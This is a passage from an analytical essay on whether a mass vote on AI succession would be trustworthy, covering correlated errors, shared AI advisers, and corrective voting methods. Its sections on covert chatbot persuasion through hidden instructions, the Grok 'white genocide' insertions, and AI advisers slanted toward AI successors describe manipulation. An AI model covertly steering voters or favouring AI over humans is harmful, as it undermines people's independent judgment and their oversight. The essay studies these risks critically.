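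Broomell and Budescu find that an additional judge usually improves a group's accuracy more than an additional cue does. This is useful for a small panel but not for a national electorate, because the gain from adding judges shrinks quickly. If the correlation between judges is 0.6, averaging two judges' estimates raises the correlation with the truth by about 12 percent, and averaging infinitely many raises it by only 29 percent, most of which ten judges already provide.

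### When most forecasters were wrong in the same direction

Errors in people's views about AI can be measured once their forecasts come due. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

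| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters: AI scores 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, again well above average: 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI reliably completes three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
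| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median AI researcher: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. If their errors had been independent and as likely to be too early as too late, the median would have been close to the true date, but it was almost three decades too late. If these researchers had voted on whether AI would solve such a problem before 2030, a majority would probably have voted "no", and asking another thousand would not have helped.

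Todd's account of his forecasts suggests how such an error can arise. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Anyone who hedged the same way on the same data would have made the same mistake.

The same unexpectedly fast progress affected the results of most of the five forecasts in the table, so they are not five separate tests. They show a large shared error in one period, which is not enough to estimate how strongly errors about AI are usually correlated. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

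The company leaders erred in the opposite direction, so including them in an average would have improved it slightly. But in a national vote, their few ballots would make no difference. The superforecasters' excellent record on geopolitics did not carry over to AI, so competence on one class of questions may not show competence on another.

These forecasts concern facts, but the correct answer on AI succession depends on more than facts. Someone who underestimates progress may vote "no" because they picture the successors as crude machines, or "yes" because a dangerous takeover seems too remote to worry about. So the forecasts don't show which side that error would favour.

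The forecasts bear even less directly on the moral question. By the end of 2025, Todd had learned from the early mistakes and was putting more weight on the faster trend, but voters get no such feedback on their moral judgments about AI. Still, the forecasts show that well-informed people can make the same mistakes about AI, which makes it harder to assume that they wouldn't on a moral question.

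### Common causes that have nothing to do with the truth

The common causes that misled the forecasters were *evidential*. *Non-evidential* causes, such as the frightening film in the earlier examples, influence votes but would be just as likely whichever answer was correct. Real films may well have this kind of influence. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

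Some common causes of people's views about AI combine evidence with influences that aren't evidence. If an AI company releases a video announcing that its system has made a medical discovery, the discovery is evidence about what such systems can do, but the video's triumphant music isn't.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit describes a possible cause of "yes" votes other than evidence. Kulveit begins with several reasons why AI progress is painful to think about. People who build AI want to see themselves as heroes, yet many know the arguments that their work could end in catastrophe. People find it sad to think about becoming obsolete and dreadful to think about extinction. They also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned to associate technology with progress.

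An idea that relieves this discomfort spreads more easily than its rivals, whether or not it is true. Kulveit compares the spread of ideas to evolution, because people recombine existing ideas and the combinations that satisfy a need survive. Many of the ideas needed for a defence of AI succession already exist, including contempt for human cruelty, the extension of moral concern to new groups, the image of AI systems as children, and the belief that history has a direction. Together they make a frightening prospect seem noble or inevitable.

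Kulveit expects the pressure to grow as more powerful AI approaches and to be strongest among people close to AI development, which limits what the argument implies for a national vote. One reader objects that few people both work on AI and accept that it could be catastrophic. Another replies that the other sources of discomfort affect many more people. Pew's survey, which did not ask about succession, offers little sign that comforting ideas have won over the public so far. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but they are also more likely to expect it to harm society.

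The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a more fundamental objection. He thinks it is bad practice to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and adds that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Other readers suggest that belief in AI risk may offer the thrill of possessing a secret, and that being nearly certain of doom may be a relief because then no single failure matters much. Kulveit accepts that several examples would have been better than one.

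Another reader argues that many people reach their views on succession by reasoning about value and consciousness, and that if we explained all these views as a way to reduce discomfort, we could dismiss almost any belief. Kulveit answers that these subjects are so hard to reason about that people can construct impressive arguments for nearly anything, so they tend to choose arguments that fit what they already believe. Kulveit also says that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of succession in question. Both points may be fair, but they also apply to arguments against succession, and neither shows how many people hold a view because it is comforting.

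Such a measurement would be difficult. Kulveit's theory implies that support for succession should be unusually common among AI developers. But developers also know more about AI, so better evidence could produce the same pattern. Researchers would need to compare people with similar knowledge but different personal stakes in AI.

Even if Kulveit is right, AI succession might still be desirable, since a comforting belief can be true. But a majority's support for it would be weaker evidence that it is. If a comforting story produces a large "yes" majority half the time, whichever answer is correct, and people otherwise vote as in the running example, an observer who starts at 0.5 should be only 0.6 confident in "yes" after seeing a "yes" majority. After a "no" majority, the observer should still be 0.8 confident in "no", because the story never produces that result.

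If fear produced "no" majorities in the same way, these two figures would be reversed. If comfort and fear each decided the result a quarter of the time, a majority for either side would justify a confidence of 0.65.

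## What happens when voters take advice from the same AI systems?

Few people call AI their main source of news, but many ask AI systems for other information, and voters would probably ask them about a ballot on AI. Each conversation would be private and tailored to one voter, but the advice in a hundred million conversations might come from three or four systems. If a system's usual answer were wrong, everyone who relied on that answer would be misled in the same way.

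### Copying a single adviser

A model of this situation existed long before chatbots. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) studies the reliability of majorities whose members, whether jurors or machine components, depend on one another. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an opinion leader who has no vote announces an answer. Each voter copies that answer with a fixed probability and otherwise follows a private judgment. The private judgments are independent of one another given the correct answer.

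Let the opinion leader be an AI system that recommends "yes" or "no". Here *q* is the probability that a voter copies the recommendation, and *p* is the voter's competence when judging alone. If the system is right, each voter is right with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If the system is wrong, only voters who judge for themselves can be right, so the probability falls to (1 − *q*)*p*. Once we hold the system's answer fixed, the votes are independent. A very large majority therefore survives the system's mistakes only if (1 − *q*)*p* exceeds one half, which means

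> *q* < 1 − 1/(2*p*)

If voters are each right 60 percent of the time on their own, the majority would probably be wrong once more than one in six voters copied the same wrong answer from an AI system. That limit rises to about 29 percent if voters are right 70 percent of the time, and falls to only 2 percent if they are right 51 percent of the time. Even people who never made a mistake on their own would be outvoted if more than half the electorate copied a wrong answer.

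Above the threshold, the majority is right when the system is right and wrong when the system is wrong, so it is exactly as reliable as the system. The table assumes a system that is right with probability 0.8 and voters with a competence of 0.6 when judging alone:

| Probability of copying | One voter right | Correct votes if the system is right | Correct votes if the system is wrong | Very large majority right |
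|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 64% | 54% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 72% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |

When the probability that a voter copies the AI system's advice rises from 0.1 to 0.3, every voter becomes more competent but the electorate becomes less reliable. Consulting the system is sensible for an individual voter and causes harm only when many others do the same.

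Karge and colleagues prove a more general result, for voters of unequal competence and any number of options. For a yes-or-no vote, their threshold reduces to the one above. When *q* is below it, a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the right answer even if the adviser is always wrong. Close to the threshold, the electorate may need to be very large. With a private competence of 0.6, their formula guarantees 99 percent reliability with at least about 1,440 voters if *q* is 0.1, and at least about 144,000 if *q* is 0.16.

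Boland and colleagues assumed that the leader is exactly as competent as each voter. Copying the leader then leaves each voter's competence at *p* and gives any two votes a correlation of *q*². The threshold for *q* is equivalent to Ladha's bound on correlation. Above that threshold, a very large electorate is no more reliable than a single voter.

The running example has the same structure. Its voters behave as if each copied the same source 40% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin. The source is right with probability 0.8. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 when the source is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. If voters toss a coin whenever they don't copy, the copying threshold is zero, so with any copying the source determines the outcome of a large vote.

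Unlike with most shared evidence, an observer can get an AI system's advice by asking for it. If copying is above the threshold, the observer can predict the winner from that advice, so learning who won adds no information. The size of the majority may still add some, as it can when some voters rely on private evidence, but only if the observer knows how often voters copy.

### When copying helps

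A large enough group of independent voters with a competence of 0.6 doesn't need an adviser, but less competent voters might. If their private competence were 0.45, the majority in a very large electorate would almost always be wrong. But if more than one in eleven of them copied the same AI system, and that system was right with probability 0.8, the majority would also be right with probability 0.8.

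Copying can also protect an electorate from misleading evidence. Suppose the voters in the running example can consult a system that is right with probability 0.95, whether or not the shared evidence misleads them. If *q* is below two sevenths (about 29 percent), the shared evidence determines the result and the majority is right with probability 0.8. Above that level, the system's advice determines the result and the majority is right with probability 0.95. If the system were right with probability only 0.7, raising *q* above two sevenths would lower the majority's reliability from 0.8 to 0.7.

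This benefit depends on the system being right when the public evidence is misleading. A system that only read the same evidence better than people do would not provide it, since even a perfect reading leaves the majority's limit at 0.8.

Voters could do better by knowing when to ignore the advice. Estlund calculates how much this can matter. Suppose a system is right in eight cases out of ten, and a voter agrees with it in eight out of ten. If the voter's two disagreements fall on the system's two mistakes, the voter is right all ten times. If they fall on two of its correct answers, the voter is right only six times. If they fall at random, the voter's competence is 0.68. Estlund calls the random case "blind partial deference" and compares it to following the editorials of the *New York Times* most of the time with no particular ability to tell where the paper is likely to be wrong.

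According to Estlund, voters who defer blindly to a fallible leader lose their independence, and they can keep it only by adding some wisdom of their own. Copying an AI system with a fixed probability is blind deference of this kind. To add their own wisdom on AI succession, voters would need to recognise when the system was likely to be wrong, but they have never seen its advice on such a question succeed or fail.

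### Do several AI systems amount to several advisers?

Suppose three AI systems each advise a third of the electorate, and each system is right with probability 0.8. Each voter copies their system's advice with probability 0.3 and otherwise votes correctly with probability 0.6. If the systems' mistakes are independent, the majority in a very large electorate is wrong only when all three systems are wrong, so it is right with probability 0.992. If the systems always make the same mistakes, that probability is 0.8, as with one system. Karge and colleagues treat this as the worst case and analyse a single leader for that reason. If a shared flaw misleads all three systems in 15 percent of cases and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability of about 0.85.

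Several studies suggest that real AI systems have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where each question had three wrong answers, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance.

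Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Voters who consulted only the most accurate models would therefore get advice with relatively similar errors.

These percentages do not carry over to a ballot. A tempting wrong option will attract many models for the same reason it attracts many students, so random guessing is a low baseline, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. The larger problem is that any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are identical. Such a ballot calls for measuring how often two systems are wrong about the same question, which a statistic limited to questions both got wrong cannot do.

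Another part of the study offers a closer comparison. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between the models' ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual one shifts both models' gaps in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but the twenty AI opinions clearly differed much less than twenty independent ones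 would have.

The 2026 test of nine AI judges did measure whether the systems made mistakes on the same items, and it found that the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. But those items had known answers, and the correlation between the systems' mistakes may not hold for moral advice.

Open-ended questions are closer to what a voter might ask. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 questions that allow many good answers, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

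Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such scores are high partly because the answers respond to the same question. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as a reference point, and these have a similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

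Some of the effect survives the critique. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Neither paper put its questions to people as well, so neither shows that models are more alike than humans are. Kim and colleagues do cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that found models to be more alike on creative tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues made the answers more varied just by changing the instructions, so voters who ask the question in their own words might receive more varied advice than one standard question would suggest.

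For a vote, studies of whether AI systems make the same errors matter more than studies of whether they write in a similar style, because several systems can all describe time as a river without any of them being wrong. The studies of errors make it implausible that consulting three systems is like consulting three independent advisers, but they cannot show how close the three would be to a single adviser on AI succession.

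### Open persuasion and covert influence

So far we have assumed that a voter either copies the system or ignores it. In practice, a system's arguments may move people part of the way toward its position. Experiments have most often measured this with open persuasion, where someone agrees to discuss a political issue with a system that argues for one side.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated conversation. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised agreement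 by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The AI systems seem to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. An AI system restricted to messages of human length and speed made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. Persuasion was also more closely related to the total number of claims than to the number of accurate ones, and people who had heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

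A skilled persuader makes voters more competent only when it argues for the correct answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would help with the factual part of a vote on AI succession, but it would help less with the moral part, where someone can argue for the wrong side without saying anything false.

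The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation early in a long campaign would therefore matter much less than one just before the vote.

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could do something similar covertly, and a single change to a system's instructions would reach all its users at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's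 view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Covert influence for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support on a yes-or-no version of the question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

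The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up a basic income. Forty percent of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Users who were likely to raise suitable subjects received more than twice as many of its arguments as those who were not, but their opinions shifted no more. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company might achieve more, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to do so.

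In an electorate of independent voters with a competence of 0.6, the correct answer would normally get 60 percent of the vote. If every voter had an open conversation with a system that favoured the wrong answer, and the 21-point shift applied, that would drop to 39 percent. Covert influence would leave it at 59 percent, so only open persuasion would change the result. For open persuasion alone to do so, nearly half of all voters would have to take part shortly before the vote. This estimate probably still exaggerates the effect, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, whereas a system that took one side would spend much of its time on people who already agreed.

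A one-point shift can matter. Under Condorcet's theorem, a huge electorate is almost infallible even when each voter's competence is only 0.51, and a one-point drop would remove its entire advantage. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction.

AI systems can persuade people on a large scale only if people start conversations with them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of US conversations with the AI system Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not produced visible effects in the world, even though every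 campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

I would not rely on this for a vote on AI succession. People have little reason to ask a chatbot about a Senate race, since parties and newspapers offer plenty of advice, but they have an obvious reason to ask one about AI. Neither of the situations in the experiments matches that of a voter who asks a familiar system which answer is right and gets a calm reply. That voter wants the advice, and the system need not be trying to persuade anyone. The experiments do not estimate how often such voters would adopt the recommendation, which is *q* in the copying model.

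### An adviser that belongs to the successors

An AI system has no stake in most of the questions people ask it, but in a vote on AI succession the adviser belongs to the class of beings that would replace humanity. Courts remove judges who have a stake in a case, even without evidence that they have been unfair, and voters might reasonably want the same precaution with AI advisers.

An AI system could give slanted advice without wanting power or anything else. The slant could come from its training data, which includes decades of fiction and argument about machines that replace people, or from the company behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and some suppliers would have a large commercial interest in the outcome of a vote on AI succession.

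The slant could also favour "no". A company that has promised to keep humans in control might train its systems to recommend "no" to everyone who asks. This might reassure people, but if the voters who copied that advice were numerous enough to decide the result, a "no" majority would not be evidence that "no" was the right answer.

If an AI system's advice is partly slanted toward one side, a majority for that side would be weaker evidence than a majority against it. The same would be true if a comforting story produced some of the "yes" votes. Advice against the system's slant deserves more trust, as a confession does, but an observer has to know which way the system leans to recognise such advice.

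Researchers have tested whether language models favour AI over people, though not on AI succession. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. For consumer products and scientific papers, the models mostly preferred the item described by a model. The researchers worry that AI systems with economic power could discriminate against humans in general without anyone intending it.

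One explanation would be that each model prefers its own writing to that of other models, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found no sign of this. A taste shared by all models is more worrying for an electorate, because it would not cancel out among voters who used different systems, as biases towards each model's own text might partly have done.

We can infer little from either finding about how AI systems would advise voters on succession. The descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. A model may prefer another model's prose because it is clear or familiar, without giving any weight to the writer's interests. Developers also have little reason to correct a slight bias in product choices, but strong reasons to train their systems carefully on whether AI should replace humanity. A more general bias in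 favour of AI, the subject of *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), would be more relevant. Even so, a system that recommended AI products too readily might firmly oppose handing the future to AI.

A more direct experiment would ask each system the ballot question many times, changing only who the heirs are. In one version AI systems would replace humanity, and in another the heirs would be some other beings with the same abilities and inner lives, who would treat the remaining humans the same way. A system that recommended stepping aside only for the AI heirs would be showing the bias toward AI that voters have reason to fear. A system that gave the same advice in both versions could still be wrong.

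## Can a vote be designed to make its voters more independent without making them less competent?

Banning AI advice before a vote on AI succession would remove one source of shared error, but voters would still follow the same news and hear the same experts. Removing those sources too would make the vote less reliable, because people who knew nothing about AI would do no better than coin tosses. Their errors would be independent, but each voter's competence would be one half, and so would the majority's reliability, compared with 0.8 in the running example.

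### Fresh evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann think a huge majority may be practically infallible in one situation. *Jury Theorems* describes chemists who must judge whether a liquid contains a certain molecule. Each does a separate experiment and votes based only on its result, so every additional chemist adds new evidence. Condorcet's conclusion holds if the errors are independent and each experiment is more likely to be right than wrong, whether or not the molecule is present.

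The conditions are strict. The chemists must not exchange information before voting. Nothing except the correct answer may affect more than one experiment, so the liquid must not be acidic enough to spoil every test. It must always be possible to produce more evidence. According to the entry, this is roughly realistic where people can run experiments, but not in most political decisions, where the knowable facts are limited.

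Few voters could run experiments on AI succession, so researchers would have to do it for them. Voters would then have only as many independent pieces of evidence as there are research programmes, however many people vote. Suppose five programmes each reach the correct answer with probability 0.8, independently of one another. The probability that most of them are right is 0.94. But they might all rely on the same mistaken theory of consciousness. If a shared flaw like this misleads all five in one case out of ten, and each programme is still right with probability 0.8 overall, the probability that most are right falls to 0.89. Adding more programmes with the same flaw could never raise it above 0.9.

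Programmes based on rival theories would therefore be more useful than many that share the same theory. They would help less with the moral part of the question, because no experiment settles it and philosophers at different universities read much the same arguments.

Reversible trials could also produce new evidence. A town might let AI systems make its public decisions for five years and then choose whether to take the power back. But fifty towns using the same system would mostly be repeating one test. All such trials would differ from succession because people could still correct the system or switch it off. If the system worked well only under those conditions, every trial would overstate how well it would work after succession.

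A country could instead hold several votes over the years and accept succession only if "yes" won every time. Suppose "no" is correct, and the evidence at each of three votes is misleading with probability 0.2, independently of the other votes. The probability that "yes" wins all three is then only 0.008. But if "yes" were correct, it would win all three only about half the time.

However, evidence from different years is unlikely to be independent. If half of the risk at each vote came from a flaw that persisted through all three votes, the probability of three mistaken "yes" majorities would be about 0.10. The correct answer might also change between votes, because the AI systems available in twenty years could be very different from today's.

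### Separate sources

Seeing what others think can make people more accurate individually but less accurate as a group. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who first looked at the existing forecasts made more accurate forecasts but gave less weight to their private information, which made the average of all forecasts less accurate.

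Users who looked might have known less to begin with. To rule this out, Da and Huang worked with the website to hide the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users. These users' forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was more accurate. In a pilot with 13 stocks, users could revise their forecasts after seeing the others. The average before revision was more accurate for ten stocks and less accurate for two, with one tie. The website began hiding the average forecast from all users in November 2015.

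A ban on opinion polls before a vote on AI succession would similarly make it harder for voters to copy the majority. But Estimize's users had useful information of their own, for instance as employees or customers of the companies. Hiding polls also would not reduce errors that come from shared news or experts.

A more ambitious design would give different groups of voters different experts, media or AI advisers. Suppose each voter follows their adviser with probability 0.7 and otherwise votes the other way, as voters do with the shared evidence in the running example. The groups are equally large, and the electorate is huge:

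| Advisers | Each adviser is right | One voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Three, independent | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Three, independent | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Five, independent | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Three, with a shared flaw that misleads all of them in 20% of cases | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Three equally good, independent advisers beat the single one only if each is right more than about 71% of the time. Another option is to keep the strongest adviser for one group and give the other two groups weaker ones, which improves the result if each weaker adviser is right more than two thirds of the time. Since AI models tend to make similar mistakes, three AI advisers might be closer to the last row of the table than to the second.

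Assigning advisers would give enormous power to whoever chose them, and it would work only if voters did not tell each other what their advisers said. But voters may not need separate advisers. Suppose everyone hears all three advisers from the second row and follows the majority of them with probability 0.7. A very large electorate is again right with probability 0.84, and each voter's competence rises from 0.60 to 0.64. Voters can share sources by deliberating. *Jury Theorems* explains that deliberation makes voters' sources more alike but gives each voter a wider range of them.

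Separation helps when people who hear all three advisers would mostly follow the same one, perhaps the most famous. Several panels of randomly chosen citizens could provide some of this benefit without controlling what the whole country reads. Each panel would hear different experts, reach its own conclusion and then publish it.

### Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer

Statistical corrections try to learn more from people's answers without changing their sources. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method in which people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

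For example, most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict a very high "yes" vote for Philadelphia. The actual "yes" vote is lower than their average prediction, so the method correctly selects "no".

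Something similar could happen with AI succession if only a minority ever came across the best evidence for it. Suppose people know that "no" would get 90 percent of the vote if "no" were correct and 60 percent if "yes" were correct. "No" wins in both cases, so knowing the winner doesn't help. Voters don't know which case they are in, so their predictions fall between 60 and 90 percent. If the two answers are equally probable beforehand, "no" voters predict 78 percent and "yes" voters predict 66 percent:

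| Correct answer | Average prediction for "no" | Actual vote for "no" | Answer the method selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 77% | 90% | "No" |
| "Yes" | 73% | 60% | "Yes" |

Confidence ratings cannot replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which perfectly rational people would cast the same votes with the same confidence, even though the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

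In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. The art questions show how voting can magnify a shared bias. Everyone knows that most artworks are fairly cheap. Given a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10 percent chance. The method corrected this by accepting "expensive" when it had about a quarter of the votes.

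All these questions had known answers. Prelec and colleagues also recommend the method for questions whose answers nobody can verify, and they prove that with ideal respondents it selects the best answer given the available evidence. The proof assumes that people's private information is independent given the correct answer, and that people know how common each kind of information would be if either answer were correct. Voters on AI succession have no past successions from which to learn how common each kind would be.

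People can also misjudge each other's opinions for reasons unrelated to the truth. If voters expected 3 percent support for AI succession and 6 percent actually supported it, the method would select "yes" against the wishes of 94 percent of them.

In the running example, the method has no advantage over a large majority vote. Suppose the shared evidence points to "yes", so about 70 percent vote "yes". Voters know that they may have misread the evidence, so on average they predict that only 53 percent will. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular whether the evidence is good or misleading, so the method, like the majority, is right with probability 0.8. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong.

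Later tests used future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the method to a season of American football. After correcting a coding error, they found that it had predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote among the same self-described experts. In one game, people expected 20 percent to pick the Cleveland Browns and 22 percent did, so the method selected the Browns, who lost.

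Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further studies:

| Forecasts | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football games, best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections of 2018, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
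| US elections of 2018, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| US elections of 2018, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The gains were small and mostly limited to people who had shown their knowledge on a test. An election organiser could test voters' knowledge of AI, but there is no agreed test of expertise on whether AI systems should replace humanity.

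### Correcting estimates for shared information

When a hundred people base their estimates partly on the same report, a simple average gives that report too much weight. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. They then use the difference between the two to correct the average, which they call *pivoting*. The simplest version is:

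> corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about others)

Suppose people estimate what percentage of today's jobs AI systems could do in ten years, and the true figure is 60. Everyone has read a report with an estimate of 20, while their private observations average 60. If they weigh the two equally, their estimates average 40. When they guess what others will say, they rely more on the report because they know everyone has read it, so their guesses average 30. The correction adds the difference between these two averages, 10, to the average estimate, which gives 50 and is closer to the truth.

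In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes doubling the correction, which would give exactly 60 here. In twelve sets of real judgments, including calorie counts, grocery prices and quiz questions, the simplest version of pivoting always had a smaller error than the plain average. In eight of the twelve sets, doubling the correction gave the best results of all the methods Rilling compared.

Pivoting depends on people having separate private information. In one set of experiments, people saw some tosses of a biased coin and estimated how often it would land on heads. When everyone saw the same tosses plus some of their own, the simplest version of pivoting reduced the error by 29 percent. When the better-informed people had all seen the same extra tosses, it reduced the error by only 8 percent, which was not statistically significant.

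If people knew only what was in the report, they would estimate 20 and expect everyone else to say 20. The difference would be zero, so pivoting would not correct the mistake. It would fail in the same way on the ballot question if everyone had the same misleading evidence and gave the same probability that "yes" was correct.

A more powerful method would have the same limitation. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, ask everyone how probable "yes" is, and ask two people who disagree to predict the average answer. Each prediction combines the average that would arise if "yes" were correct with the average that would arise if "no" were correct. The two predictions give two equations, which can be solved for both averages and compared with the actual average. In an infinite population, the match identifies the correct answer, but only if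 each person's information is nearly independent of almost everyone else's, given that answer. Chen and colleagues point out that if everyone has the same information, there is effectively only one opinion and nothing to aggregate.

### Better evidence for everyone

Better shared evidence can raise the limit that Dietrich and Spiekermann derive for a very large majority, while adding voters cannot.

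Researchers can improve that evidence without knowing the correct answer, by looking for particular ways it might mislead people. For example, they could train an AI system on text that never mentions feelings and see whether it still described them. If it didn't, voters would have a reason to give such descriptions less weight. Suppose AI systems' imitation of human writing accounts for half of the 0.2 probability that the evidence is misleading, and that researchers expose it in four cases out of five. The evidence would then point the right way with probability 0.88.

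The table compares the remedies using the figures from the earlier examples. Voters again follow the evidence or advice they receive with probability 0.7:

| Remedy | Correlation between votes | One voter is right | Very large majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Three advisers, one for each group | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| The same three advisers, heard by everyone | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
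| The surprisingly popular answer, with only shared evidence | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Research that exposes one misleading pattern | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Five independent research programmes, published for everyone | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

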